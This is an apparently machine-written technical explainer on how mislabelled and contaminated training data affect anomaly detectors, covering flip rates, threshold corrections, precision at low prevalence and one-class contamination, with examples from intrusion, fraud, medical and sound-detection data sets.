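# Training anomaly detectors on contaminated data: mislabelled examples, spurious positives and label smoothing

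## Rare events and the ways their training data goes wrong

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for rare cases that differ from most of the data, such as a network intrusion or a fraudulent payment. A positive is a case of the rare event, a negative is any other case, and the prevalence π is the share of all cases that are truly positive. Prevalence is often tiny. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of 30 detection algorithms on 57 data sets, includes a fraud data set in which 492 of 284,807 records (0.17%) are positive.

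Anomaly detectors are often trained on records that contain labelling mistakes. An analyst may miss an attack, leaving it labelled as normal traffic, or a script may mark a whole hour of traffic as hostile, including the ordinary connections. Because positives are rare, such mistakes affect the positive labels much more than the negative ones. A 1% labelling error rate makes about one in a hundred labelled positives wrong when the classes are equal in size, but about nine in ten when only one event in a thousand is positive.

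### Scores, thresholds and precision

A detector uses the features x of a case to compute a score s(x), which is higher for more suspicious cases, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold λ. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025) explain in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* that this form is popular because a detector only has to rank cases by how normal they look, which is easier than estimating how probable each one is. Training determines how the detector scores cases, but the threshold is a separate decision. An operator who lowers it catches more positives but also gets more false alarms.

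Suppose a detector screens 1,000,000 events, of which 1,000 are positive, and misclassifies 1% of the positives and 1% of the negatives.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Truly negative | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that raise an alarm, here 9,990 / 999,000 = 1%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of actual positives that raise no alarm, here 10 / 1,000 = 1%. Precision is the share of alarms raised by actual positives, here 990 / 10,980, or about 9%. So the detector is right about 99% of all events, but about ten of every eleven alarms are false. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time.

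Nothing in that table depends on bad labels. Precision follows from prevalence and the two error rates alone:

precision = π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π) · FPR]

When π is small and the detector misses little, precision is close to π / (π + FPR), so it depends on how the false-positive rate compares with the prevalence. To make half the alarms genuine at a prevalence of 0.1%, the detector above would need a false-positive rate just under 0.1%, about a tenth of its current rate. Detecting more positives would hardly help, because catching all 1,000 would add only ten correct alarms, against 9,990 false ones. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, a survey of 89 public data sets, give a milder case, in which one attack per hundred benign events and the same 1% error rates produce 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones.

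*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.879 for one detector of hijacked AI agents. AUC is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, so it doesn't depend on a threshold or on prevalence. With the threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, and attacks making up 2% of cases, the detector raised 12.2 false alarms for each true one. That ratio implies a false-positive rate of roughly 20%, if the detector met its 80% target. At 0.1% prevalence, its precision falls to 0.4%, or about 250 alarms per attack caught. Precision also depends on which negatives an evaluation includes, since several of the paper's detectors flagged difficult benign cases more often than ordinary ones.

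Prevalence can change which detector an operator should prefer. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), correcting for prevalence reversed the practical conclusion from the main results on AI-generated images. At 1% prevalence, a single detector had a precision of 57% and an ensemble of detectors only 13%, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was 9.4 times higher. False alarms waste time, and staff who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the true ones, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) calls alarm fatigue.

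### Learning from benign data and learning from labels

A one-class detector trains only on data presumed benign and flags whatever departs from it. Some draw a boundary around the training cases, some estimate where benign cases are dense, and others store the training cases' features for later comparison. The approach needs no labelled positives and can in principle flag kinds of attack that nobody has seen before. It depends on the benign-data assumption, that the training data contains no anomalies. The contamination rate ε is the share of anomalies in the supposedly benign data. As ε grows, the detector comes to treat the anomalous regions as normal too.

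A two-class classifier trains towards a target of 1 for each labelled positive and 0 for each labelled negative. Its score estimates the posterior, the probability that a case is positive given its features. Label smoothing at rate r replaces a hard target y by (1 − r)y + r/K, where K is the number of classes. With two classes, 1 becomes 1 − r/2 and 0 becomes r/2.

Labels help much less when there are few of them. Han and colleagues measured this by revealing the labels of only some of the anomalies in each training set. With 1% of the anomalies labelled, fully supervised methods, which are two-class classifiers, reached a median AUC of 60.8%, while semi-supervised methods, most of which combine a few labels with unlabelled data, reached 75.6%. Most of the classifiers needed labels for about 10% of the anomalies before they outperformed the best detector that used no labels. Classifiers also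 risk missing kinds of anomaly that the labelled examples do not cover. For these reasons, one-class detectors remain in use, and the purity of benign data matters as much as the accuracy of labels.

### Hidden anomalies, spurious positives and flawed synthetic anomalies

A hidden anomaly is a positive example that appears in the training data as a negative because it is unlabelled or mislabelled. Commonly, nobody noticed it. In *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024) point to attacks already under way while an organisation collects traffic it assumes is clean, misconfigured equipment, and adversaries who deliberately plant malicious samples. Patra and Ben Taieb give an industrial example, in which maintenance data already contains unnoticed defects.

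Even carefully labelled data can contain anomalies marked as normal. CICIDS2017 is a widely used data set of simulated user traffic and staged attacks, divided into flows, each a record of one network connection. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) found in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* that the software that builds the flows sometimes swapped source and destination. The labelling rule looked for the attacker's address on only one side of the flow, so it labelled some reversed attack flows benign. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) found in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* that whole stages of an infiltration attack were labelled benign in the successor data set, CIC 2018.

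A spurious positive is the opposite error, a training example labelled positive that is really benign. Event windows are a common source. CICIDS2017 labels a flow as an attack if it ran between the attacker's and the victim's addresses during the attack's time window, whatever its content. Connections in which the attacker sent no data therefore counted as attacks, and the published windows were also imprecise. TON IoT, a data set of traffic from connected devices, used a similar rule. Flood and colleagues found that routine look-ups of domain names made up 55% of its functioning flows labelled as denial of service (an attempt to overwhelm a server) and 28% of those labelled as cross-site scripting (an attack through malicious code in web pages). Goldschmidt and Chudá note that even an infected machine sends legitimate traffic, which domain experts may struggle to tell apart from malicious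 traffic.

If a detector automatically selects the events that go into a data set, every false alarm becomes a spurious positive label, and the table above shows how many there can be. According to *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), these false alarms resemble genuine events in their features because the same rule produces both. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines and sensor failures as other causes of mislabelling.

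Synthetic anomalies are artificial examples made to serve as positives in training. Their makers label them when they create them, so the labels look certain, but an example that falls among normal cases is still a spurious positive. In UNSW-NB15, another intrusion data set, Flood and colleagues found staged routing attacks that changed only minor details of the protocol and produced flows statistically identical to benign ones. One tool in CICIDS2017 was meant to exhaust a web server by holding each connection open for about two minutes, but Engelen and colleagues found that its requests included an instruction to close the connections, which defeated the attack.

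Numerical recipes have the same weakness. To make "local" anomalies, Han and colleagues fit a mixture of bell curves to the normal data, multiply the covariance by five, and sample from the result. With a single feature and a single bell curve, about 63% of these anomalies would fall within two standard deviations of the mean, as do 95% of normal cases. The overlap shrinks with more features, because a case has to look ordinary on all of them.

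### A million events with 1% of the labels flipped

The flip rate e0 is the chance that a true negative is labelled positive, and e1 is the chance that a true positive is labelled negative. Label noise is class-conditional when these chances depend only on the true class and not on the features of the case.

If 1% of all labels are flipped at random in the earlier example of a million events, 1,000 of them truly positive, then e0 = e1 = 1%. Of the 999,000 negatives, 9,990 become spurious positives. Of the 1,000 positives, 990 keep their label and 10 become hidden anomalies. The data set now has 10,980 labelled positives, about 91% of them wrong, and 989,020 labelled negatives, of which 10, or roughly one in 99,000, are wrong.

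These counts match the earlier table because a labelling process is itself a detector, with a false-positive rate of e0 and a false-negative rate of e1. The share of labelled positives that are wrong is therefore one minus the precision of the labelling:

wrong share = (1 − π)e0 / [(1 − π)e0 + π(1 − e1)]

At low prevalence, e0 dominates this expression. To reduce the wrong share from 91% to 10%, the labellers could make at most 110 spurious positives, an e0 of about one in 9,000. Missed positives contaminate the labels far less. If e0 were zero and e1 were 50%, all 500 labelled positives would be genuine, and the 500 missed positives would make up 0.05% of the labelled negatives.

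The same 1% of flips affects the two kinds of training very differently. A two-class classifier learns what a positive looks like from examples that are mostly benign, because its 990 genuine positives are diluted elevenfold. It can still rank cases, since random flips shift and compress the posteriors but preserve their order. A one-class detector trained on the labelled negatives loses 1% of its benign examples and takes in ten anomalies. Contamination is a bigger problem for it when there are no labels and all million events are treated as normal, which puts ε at 0.1%.

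Several of the errors described above do not fit the convenient model of random label flips. The look-ups in TON IoT are mislabelled as a group and share recognisable features, so a classifier can learn the labeller's mistake as if it were a rule.

### How common contamination is

Studies of contaminated training data often cite *ADBench*, where the median share of anomalies across the 57 data sets is 5%, and 40 of the sets are below 10%. Patra and Ben Taieb cite this median alongside the usual practice of testing contamination rates from 0% to 20%. The median is partly a product of design, because Han and colleagues left out data sets with an anomaly share above 40% and set the share to 5% themselves in several image and text collections. The shares also vary widely. A set of e-mail traffic records, for example, has 30 anomalies in 95,156 cases, or 0.03%. More importantly, these are shares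 of known anomalies in labelled collections, so they equal the contamination rate only when a detector is trained on the whole collection as though it were benign. If the obvious anomalies are removed first, the rate will be lower and usually unknown.

Researchers have counted labelling errors directly in security data, but mostly in data from testbeds, because real traffic contains private information that operators can rarely share. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the CICIDS2017 flows, then checked whether each labelled attack, except port scans, carried any data from the attacker. This had a large effect on the smaller classes.

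| Attack class | Labelled flows | Flows left after the check | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 679 | 27 | 96% |
| Web brute force | 1,365 | 151 | 89% |
| Botnet | 2,208 | 738 | 67% |
| Denial of service (Hulk) | 159,048 | 158,469 | 0.4% |

The check removed only about 2% of the labelled positives across all attack classes, so a single error rate for the data set would not have revealed the damage. A random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, had an overall accuracy of 0.99 before and after the corrections, while its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the share of positives caught) on botnet traffic rose from 0.53 to 0.99. Since the corrections changed the training and test labels together, the gain does not show how much of the earlier failure came from bad training. The check also involves judgement, because an operator who wants to hear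 about failed attack attempts would call many of the removed flows genuine positives. Engelen and colleagues accordingly gave these flows a separate "attempted" label before counting them as benign in their experiments.

Intrusion data sets other than CICIDS2017 also have labelling errors. Engelen, Flood and colleagues (2022), in *Pillars of Sand*, examined 67 attack classes in five intrusion data sets by hand and found mislabelled data in 20 of the classes. In six classes, more than half the flows were mislabelled.

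Corrected releases have not solved the problem. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) describes CICIDS2017 as still one of the most used intrusion benchmarks. Its experiments start from a corrected version and also remove duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, which leaves 1,432,904 distinct benign flows and 104 distinct web attacks. If a labelling rule mislabelled one benign flow in 10,000 as a web attack, it would create about 143 spurious positives, more than the number of genuine web attacks.

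## How mislabelled examples move the decision boundary

A classifier trained on faulty labels learns the probability that a case is labelled positive, which can differ greatly from the probability that it is positive. If the labelling errors depend only on the true class, with flip rates e0 for negatives and e1 for positives, a formula relates the two probabilities and gives how far the decision boundary of a fixed alarm rule moves.

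### From the clean posterior to the noisy one

Take a case whose clean posterior is p. It can get a positive label in two ways. Either it is truly positive (probability p) and the labeller gets it right (probability 1 − e1), or it is truly negative (probability 1 − p) and the labeller makes a mistake (probability e0). Adding the two gives

noisy posterior = p(1 − e1) + (1 − p)e0 = (1 − e0 − e1)p + e0

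The noisy posterior is a linear function of the clean posterior, equal to e0 for a certain negative and 1 − e1 for a certain positive. Novello and Tonello (2025) prove in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* that the best possible neural network follows the same line under a family of training losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The noisy posterior ranks examples in the same order as the clean one only if e0 + e1 is below 1. If the sum equals 1, the labels carry no information about the classes, and if it exceeds 1, the ranking reverses.

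An operator who wants alarms for clean posteriors above t must therefore put the threshold on the classifier's output at

noisy threshold = (1 − e0 − e1)t + e0

If the operator leaves it at t, alarms start at a clean posterior of (t − e0) / (1 − e0 − e1) instead.

### Leaving the threshold where it was

Suppose labellers miss 30% of the positives and never label a negative as positive, so that e1 = 0.3 and e0 = 0. Fraud teams face this problem when they train on recent transactions, because some frauds are discovered only later. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) simulates it by flipping 30% of the fraud labels to 0 in its training and validation data, with recent events more likely to flip. With e1 = 0.3 and e0 = 0, the noisy posterior is 0.7p. A threshold of 0.5 on it corresponds to a clean posterior of 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71, so the detector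 raises no alarm for events whose true chance of being fraud is between 50% and 71%. This reduces false alarms but increases misses. The number of extra misses depends on how many positives are in that band, so a classifier that is nearly certain about every case misses few more. A threshold of 0.35 would restore the intended cutoff. If e1 reached 0.5, no event could score above 0.5 and the alarms would stop.

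Spurious positives are most harmful at low thresholds. An operator for whom one missed attack is as bad as 199 false alarms should raise an alarm whenever the posterior exceeds 1/200, or 0.005. If 1% of harmless training examples are labelled as attacks (e0 = 0.01), the noisy posterior of a harmless event is already 0.01, so the detector flags every event. The right threshold on the noisy posterior is about 0.015.

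| e0 | e1 | Threshold in use | Clean posterior at which alarms really start | Threshold that restores the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.0035 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 (every event) | 0.015 |

The two errors push in opposite directions, and their effects cancel at a threshold of t = e0 / (e0 + e1). Above that threshold an uncorrected detector is too strict, and below it too lenient. With equal flip rates the effects cancel at 0.5, which is why symmetric noise has a reputation for being harmless. Novello and Tonello's proof that cross-entropy tolerates symmetric noise applies to a classifier that picks the more probable class, which with two classes means a threshold of 0.5. Detectors of rare events often need far lower thresholds. If 1% of the labels in each class are flipped, a threshold of 0.011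 flags every example with a clean posterior above about 0.001, which is the average posterior when prevalence is 0.1%.

Moving the threshold correctly requires the flip rates, e0 for negatives labelled positive and e1 for positives labelled negative. If some events are certain negatives and others certain positives, the lowest and highest noisy posteriors equal e0 and 1 − e1. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) estimates the flip rates from that range. At low thresholds, the estimate must be very accurate. Suppose an operator sets the threshold to 0.015, believing that e0 is 0.01. If e0 is really 0.008, alarms start at a clean posterior of 0.007 instead of 0.005. If it is really 0.016, the detector flags everything. Correcting the training loss for the flip rates relies on the same estimates.

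### Balanced error and AUC keep their optimum

Some metrics can be optimised on corrupted labels without estimating how many labels are wrong. Balanced error is the mean of the false-positive and false-negative rates, so it gives the two classes equal weight however rare the positives are. Menon and colleagues proved that the detector with the lowest balanced error on corrupted labels also has the lowest on clean ones, and that the same holds for the highest AUC.

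The proof takes a few lines. Let a be the share of wrong labels among the labelled positives and b the share among the labelled negatives. Anyone who evaluates a detector against the corrupted labels treats all the labelled positives as real, although a fraction a of them are benign. Each time the detector rightly ignores one of those, the evaluation records a miss:

measured FNR = (1 − a) × FNR + a × (1 − FPR)

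In the same way, each hidden anomaly that the detector catches among the labelled negatives goes down as a false alarm:

measured FPR = (1 − b) × FPR + b × (1 − FNR)

The mean of the two is

corrupted balanced error = (1 − a − b) × clean balanced error + (a + b)/2

Neither a nor b depends on the detector, so the label errors shrink the gaps between detectors by the same factor and add the same constant to each detector's result. The best detector therefore stays best. The same formula holds for AUC.

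The threshold that minimises balanced error can also be set without knowing e0 and e1. Balanced error is lowest when the detector flags every event whose posterior exceeds the prevalence π. Putting t = π into the threshold formula gives (1 − e0 − e1)π + e0, which is exactly the share of events labelled positive and can be counted directly. In the example of a million events with 1% of the labels flipped, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1.098% and the detector flags the same events as before.

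The noisy labels give a much weaker signal. In that example a is 0.91 and b is about 0.00001, so 1 − a − b is about 0.09. Measured on the noisy labels, a perfect detector has a balanced error of 0.455 and an AUC of 0.545, against 0.5 on both for a useless one. Sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, so telling two detectors apart after the gap between them has shrunk to 9% of its clean value takes roughly 1 / 0.09², or about 120, times as many labelled examples. Because the flips multiplied the labelled positives by eleven, this requires only about eleven times as many raw events. The 10,980 labelled positives are about as informative as 10,980 × 0.09² = 89 clean ones, whereas a careful labeller would have supplied 1,000.

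Balanced error is also an odd goal for rare events. At a prevalence of 0.1%, one missed positive adds as much to it as 999 false alarms. A detector that misclassifies 1% of each class has a balanced error of only 0.01, even though most of its alarms are false.

### Precision, F1 and accuracy

For arbitrary label corruption, Menon and colleagues show that balanced error is essentially the only measure whose best threshold can be found without knowing the label error rates. Precision and F1 matter more to the people who respond to alarms, but finding their best thresholds does require those rates.

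Precision keeps its order under class-conditional noise but loses its value. Averaging the noisy posterior over the flagged events gives

measured precision = (1 − e0 − e1) × true precision + e0

With e1 = 0.3 and e0 = 0, a detector whose alarms are right 80% of the time appears to be right 56% of the time. Adjusting the threshold cannot bring the measured precision to 80%, because it cannot exceed 70%.

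Mislabelling can even change which of two thresholds has the higher F1. Suppose a detector's scores divide the million events into three groups: 1,000 highly suspicious events, of which 600 are positive; 4,000 mildly suspicious ones, of which 400 are positive; and 995,000 harmless ones. Flagging only the first group gives an F1 of 0.60, and flagging the first two gives 0.33. After 1% of the labels flip, the measured F1 is 0.10 for the strict rule and 0.13 for the lenient one. Tuning on these labels therefore selects the lenient rule, which raises 4,000 false alarms, over the strict rule, which raises 400. This happens because the flips create 9,990 spurious positives, nearly all among the harmless events that neither rule flags. Measured against the flipped labels, both rules miss more than 90% of the positives, and the lenient rule misses slightly fewer.

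Vulnerability detectors, which classify source code as vulnerable or safe, show a similar difference between measures. After *VulValidate* (2026) corrected the labels in BigVul, a widely used collection of such code, one detector's precision at a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell from 0.907 to 0.467, while its AUC fell only from 0.965 to 0.960. The corrections changed the training labels, the test labels and the selection of examples, so these figures do not isolate the effect of bad training data.

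Diochnos explains that symmetric noise, where every label has the same chance of flipping, does not change the expected ranking of classifiers by error rate. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that no other kind of noise guarantees this. In one of its examples, 42% of the labels flip asymmetrically, and the decision tree that looks best on the noisy validation data is 18% less accurate than the best available tree. According to *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), most methods for noisy labels aim at overall accuracy and do not control each type of error separately.

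### Memorised labels

All the results so far assume a learner with enough data to estimate the noisy posterior. A large neural network trained on a small sample can instead memorise each label, and *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) warns that deep networks can do so even when a high share of the labels is wrong. Such a network outputs nearly 1 for a spurious positive whose noisy posterior is 0.01, and new events that resemble it then raise false alarms. In the million-event example, a network that memorised its labels would learn ten false patterns for every true one. Its outputs would no longer lie on the straight line, so shifting the threshold would not correct them. Using balanced error or AUC would not help either, because Menon and colleagues' guarantee about training requires good estimates of the noisy posterior.

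### Errors that depend on the features

More data fixes memorisation, but it doesn't correct labelling errors that depend on the features. The formula for the noisy posterior still holds if the constant error rates are replaced with e0(x) and e1(x), but the decision threshold now differs between kinds of case.

Suppose a labelling script marks half of one harmless kind of traffic as hostile, much as the time-window rule in the TON IoT data set mislabelled routine domain-name look-ups. The noisy posterior of that traffic is 0.5. An event with a 40% chance of being an attack and no labelling errors has a noisy posterior of 0.4, so it ranks below the harmless traffic. No threshold can correct this order, and more data only makes the classifier learn it more reliably. AUC also falls, because the ranking is wrong. If the harmless traffic makes up one in a thousand negatives, the average e0 is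 only 0.05%, so an audit that reports a single flip rate for the whole data set would give little sign of the problem.

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, tested how the distribution of label errors affects accuracy. They trained a small neural network on artificial data with two features and up to ten overlapping classes, using 100 training examples per class and clean test labels. When errors were spread evenly over all the wrong classes, accuracy held up until the share of wrong labels passed (c − 1)/c for c classes, which is 50% with two classes and 90% with ten. When all the errors in a class went to one other class, the threshold was 50% regardless of the number of classes. When the errors fell on the cases farthest from the true class boundaries, accuracy dropped significantly with only 10% or 20% of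 the labels wrong.

Where the errors fall matters as much as how many there are. An analyst who hesitates over ambiguous cases makes mistakes near the boundary, where the two classes are almost equally likely even with clean labels. A faulty rule can mislabel a whole block of clear-cut cases and create a new boundary around them. Oyen and colleagues found this second kind of error the most harmful, and labelling by address and time window tends to produce it.

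### Missed positives against spurious positives

Experimenters can inject label errors as a fixed percentage of each class or as an equal number per class, and the choice can reverse their conclusions. Flipping 1% of each class in the million events creates 999 spurious positives for every hidden one, while flipping equal numbers creates one spurious positive for every hidden one.

The rough yardstick used above shows the difference. It multiplies the number of labelled positives, here 1,000, by (1 − a − b)² to estimate how many clean positives the flawed labels are equivalent to.

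| Errors injected | Missed positives only | Spurious positives only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the class | 990 | 91 |
| 500 labels | 500 | 667 |

At the same flip rate, spurious positives (normal examples labelled as anomalies) do far more damage than missed positives (anomalies labelled as normal). For the same number of flipped labels, missed positives do somewhat more damage, because each one removes a genuine anomaly from the positive examples. These comparisons assume class-conditional noise and a correctly set threshold. A fixed threshold skews them further.

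Zhang, Togneri and Huang (2024), in *Impact of Noisy Labels on Sound Event Detection*, tested how missing and invented labels affect neural networks that mark when a sound such as a dog's bark starts and stops. The networks do this by classifying short time frames as active or inactive. In a synthetic collection of ten-second clips with ten kinds of sound, the researchers either deleted the labels of up to 50% of the events or added labels for invented events, up to the number of real ones. They kept the test labels clean and ran each set-up at least five times. Performance deteriorated rapidly as deletions increased, but insertions caused no significant loss, even at the highest level.

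The alarm threshold stayed at 0.5 throughout, which largely explains the result. Deleting half the events makes e1 about 0.5, so the noisy posterior never exceeds 0.5 and an ideal classifier never raises an alarm. If a sound fills 10% of the frames, inserting as many false events as there are true ones makes e0 about 0.11, which moves the effective clean threshold only from 0.5 to 0.44.

The remedy that worked for Zhang and colleagues fits this account. They halved the weight of inactive frames in the training loss, which under cross-entropy amounts to lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33. F1 pooled over all the sounds rose from 42.4% to 50.7%, averaged over deletions, insertions and two other kinds of label error. The error rate, which is the number of mistakes divided by the number of true sound segments, rose only from 0.714 to 0.735. At one-sixteenth of the original weight, equivalent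 to a threshold of about 0.06, F1 fell to 35.8% and the error rate reached 3.63.

Zhang and colleagues' calculation for a model that reproduces the annotations gives a milder asymmetry between deletions and insertions. If R is the number of label errors divided by the number of true events, F1 is 2(1 − R)/(2 − R) after deletions and 2/(2 + R) after insertions, or 0.67 and 0.80 when R is 0.5. The error rate is R in both cases, but only insertions can outnumber the true events. On real recordings, they created errors by moving the cut-off at which annotators' collective judgement counted as a sound. Deletions hurt F1 more, and insertions raised the error rate more. The conclusion in their paper's title, that deletions are more detrimental, therefore depends on the measure as well as the number of errors.

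Ding, Pereira and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models*, trained classifiers to judge the quality of 78,278 half-minute recordings of patients' pulse waves, 30% of them bad. They flipped between 10% and 50% of the labels in one class at a time, and compared the two kinds of error first by percentage of labels flipped and then by number. At equal numbers of flips, labelling bad recordings good did more harm to a neural network than labelling good ones bad. If bad recordings are the positives, the more harmful error was labelling positives as negative, as in the sound study.

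Ding and colleagues suggest that this error corrupts a strict definition of good quality. The threshold formula gives another possible reason, if the classifier picks the more probable class. Flipping 10,000 bad recordings makes e1 about 0.43 and raises the effective threshold from 0.5 to 0.87, while flipping 10,000 good ones makes e0 about 0.18 and lowers it only to 0.39. The formula also explains their finding that, below 10,000 errors, random flips across both classes did less harm than flips in one class, because equal flip rates leave a threshold of 0.5 unchanged. However, bad recordings made up 30% of the data, so they were not rare, and the main measure was accuracy.

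A medical study that compared label errors by flip rate reached the opposite conclusion. Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records and Its Impact on Machine Learning*, predicted diabetes in pregnancy from 79 features recorded at the first hospital visit. Of the 27,561 pregnancies with checked labels, 11.7% were positive. They flipped between 0% and 90% of the labels in each class, trained 100 logistic regressions (simple linear classifiers) on the combinations, and tested them on clean labels. AUC and average precision, a summary of precision across all thresholds, declined gradually, and they declined more steeply with spurious positives than with missed positives.

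In that experiment, flipping 1% of the negatives mislabelled about 7.6 times as many examples as flipping 1% of the positives. At a 10% rate, spurious positives reduce 1 − a − b to 0.57, while missed positives reduce it only to 0.99. For the same number of wrong labels, the two kinds of error have nearly the same effect. By the measure above, 319 errors of either kind, a tenth of the number of positives, would make the 3,188 positives equivalent to roughly 2,900 correctly labelled ones.

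The hospital's labelling errors did little harm in training. Its records wrongly listed 771 pregnancies as diabetic (e0 = 2.3%) and missed 564 real cases (e1 = 14.3%). A logistic regression trained on these raw records reached an AUC of 0.817, the same as one trained on checked labels. The errors mattered more in testing. When the raw records supplied the test labels, average precision fell from 0.450 to 0.395, although AUC fell only to 0.814. Class-conditional errors at these rates would have lowered the measured AUC to roughly 0.75. The wrong entries therefore probably cluster among women whose features look high-risk, or the clinic's own list, which served as the truth, left out some real cases.

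Per mislabelled example, false positives can do more harm than missed positives. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) analyses the bias that arises when researchers use AI-generated labels to compare a rare group with everyone else. If the group makes up 3% of cases and misses are random, false positives cause 97% of the bias when the two errors are equally common. Misses account for half the bias only if they outnumber false positives by about 33 to 1. This is because a false positive distorts the average of the small group, while a missed member is added to the much larger comparison group and has little effect on its average. But in the paper's data on job postings, which had 4 to 15 misses per false positive, misses caused nearly all the bias because the missed postings were not a random sample of the group.

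Experiments that flip labels in both classes at once can also mislead. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* flips 10% to 40% of the positive labels on chest X-rays and a quarter of that percentage of the negative ones, to imitate automatic labelling that mostly misses findings. But for any finding present in fewer than a fifth of the images, this creates more spurious positives than missed ones, and at a prevalence of 2% it creates about twelve for each missed one. *Identification of patients at risk for pancreatic cancer in a 3-year timeframe* avoids this imbalance by flipping 20% of its cancer labels and an equal number of cancer-free labels, but it flips both together, so their effects cannot be separated. *Integrating multi-omics data through deep learning*, which studies genes that may raise the risk of autism, flips 5%, 10% or 20% of one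 class at a time and reports little variation in its own model's results.

*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) checked by hand only the code that three data sets label vulnerable, so the errors it found were all spurious positives. Measured against the corrected labels, the precision of models trained on the original data was 29%, 50% and 80% lower than it had seemed. Recall, the share of positives caught, did not change significantly, as expected, because the check could not find vulnerable code mislabelled as safe.

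*Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022) relabelled some anomalies as normal in the training logs of computer systems and left the test logs unchanged. Small amounts of mislabelling quickly degraded the detectors, and two-class classifiers were more sensitive than detectors that learn to forecast normal logs. One classifier, LogRobust, lost 37% of its performance when 1% of the data was mislabelled, according to *LogCDM* (2026). At the same noise level, the newer detector in *LogCDM* lost 0.029 of F1 on one log collection and 0.045 on another, but the direction of the label errors in that paper is unclear. The effect also depends on what the 1% is a share of. If it is 1% of all training records and anomalies make up 2% of them, then relabelling anomalies as normal at that rate hides half of the anomalies.

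## What hidden anomalies do to detectors trained on benign data

Corrections for flip rates do not apply to a one-class detector, which has no labelled positives. When a share ε of its training data is anomalous, its description of normal behaviour covers two populations at once:

training density = (1 − ε) × normal density + ε × anomalous density

The operator wants to flag departures from the benign data, but the detector learns from a mixture of benign data and hidden anomalies. How much the anomalies affect the detector depends on how tightly they cluster and on how the detector turns training data into a score.

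### Clustered and scattered anomalies

The effect of clustering is easiest to see in density estimators, which flag a case when the training density around it is low. Suppose normal cases have one feature that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 1% of the training data consists of anomalies clustered six standard deviations above the mean, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. The training density at the centre of the cluster is then the same as it is 1.8 standard deviations from the normal mean. To catch new anomalies of the same kind, the operator would also have to flag about 7% of normal cases. If the same anomalies were spread evenly between 5 and 105 standard deviations above the mean, catching them would cause only about one false alarm per 20,000 normal cases. Attacks often cluster, since one tool can produce thousands of nearly identical connections.

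Wu, Zhao and Tian (2022), in *Understanding and Mitigating Data Contamination in Deep Anomaly Detection*, analysed the mixture mathematically. They define a detector's discriminating power as the average log-likelihood its model gives to normal cases minus the average it gives to anomalies. If the model reproduces the training mixture exactly, their theorem puts the loss of discriminating power at no less than

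C0 − C1 × KL × (1 + c − ε)²

where C0, C1 and c are positive constants and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the normal and anomalous distributions differ. As ε rises from zero, the guaranteed loss rises too, fastest at the start. However, the theorem does not fix the constants. Since uncontaminated data causes no loss, the expression must be zero or negative at ε = 0, so it may guarantee nothing at small contamination rates.

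If normal and anomalous cases never overlap, the discriminating power is a constant plus log((1 − ε)/ε), so raising ε from 0.1% to 1% reduces it by about as much as raising ε from 1% to 9%.

Wu and colleagues tested a neural network on short artificial sequences, with rising sequences as normal and falling ones as anomalies. Average precision fell roughly quadratically as ε rose from 0 to 5%. Their image tests are harder to interpret because anomalies made up about 90% of the test images. A contaminated autoencoder kept an average precision between 0.92 and 1.00, but a detector that assigned random scores would have reached about 0.9.

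The theorem assumes a model flexible enough to fit any mixture, and enough data to fit it. Many detectors are less flexible, which often protects them.

### Stored neighbours and global summaries

A nearest-neighbour detector stores its training cases and scores a new case by its distance to the k-th closest one. With k = 1, a single stored anomaly gives an identical new case a score of zero and lowers the scores of nearby cases. Adding a million normal records would shrink the contaminated fraction ε, but the stored anomaly would still lower those scores. A larger k gives some protection, because with k = 5 a new attack looks normal only if at least five stored cases lie close to it.

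Global summaries react very differently. One anomaly among 100,000 cases moves the mean by a hundred-thousandth of the anomaly's distance from the average of the rest. Even when 1% of the data is anomalous, the mean moves by only 1% of the distance between the normal and anomalous averages.

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how densely training cases surround a new case with how densely they surround its neighbours. If a tight group of hidden anomalies is at least as large as the neighbourhood LOF uses, it looks like a small normal cluster, and a new anomaly inside it gets an ordinary score. Angle-based outlier detection (ABOD) measures how much the directions to nearby training cases vary. This variation is low for an outlier because the other cases all lie in roughly the same direction from it. Hidden anomalies on its other sides increase the variation and make it look normal.

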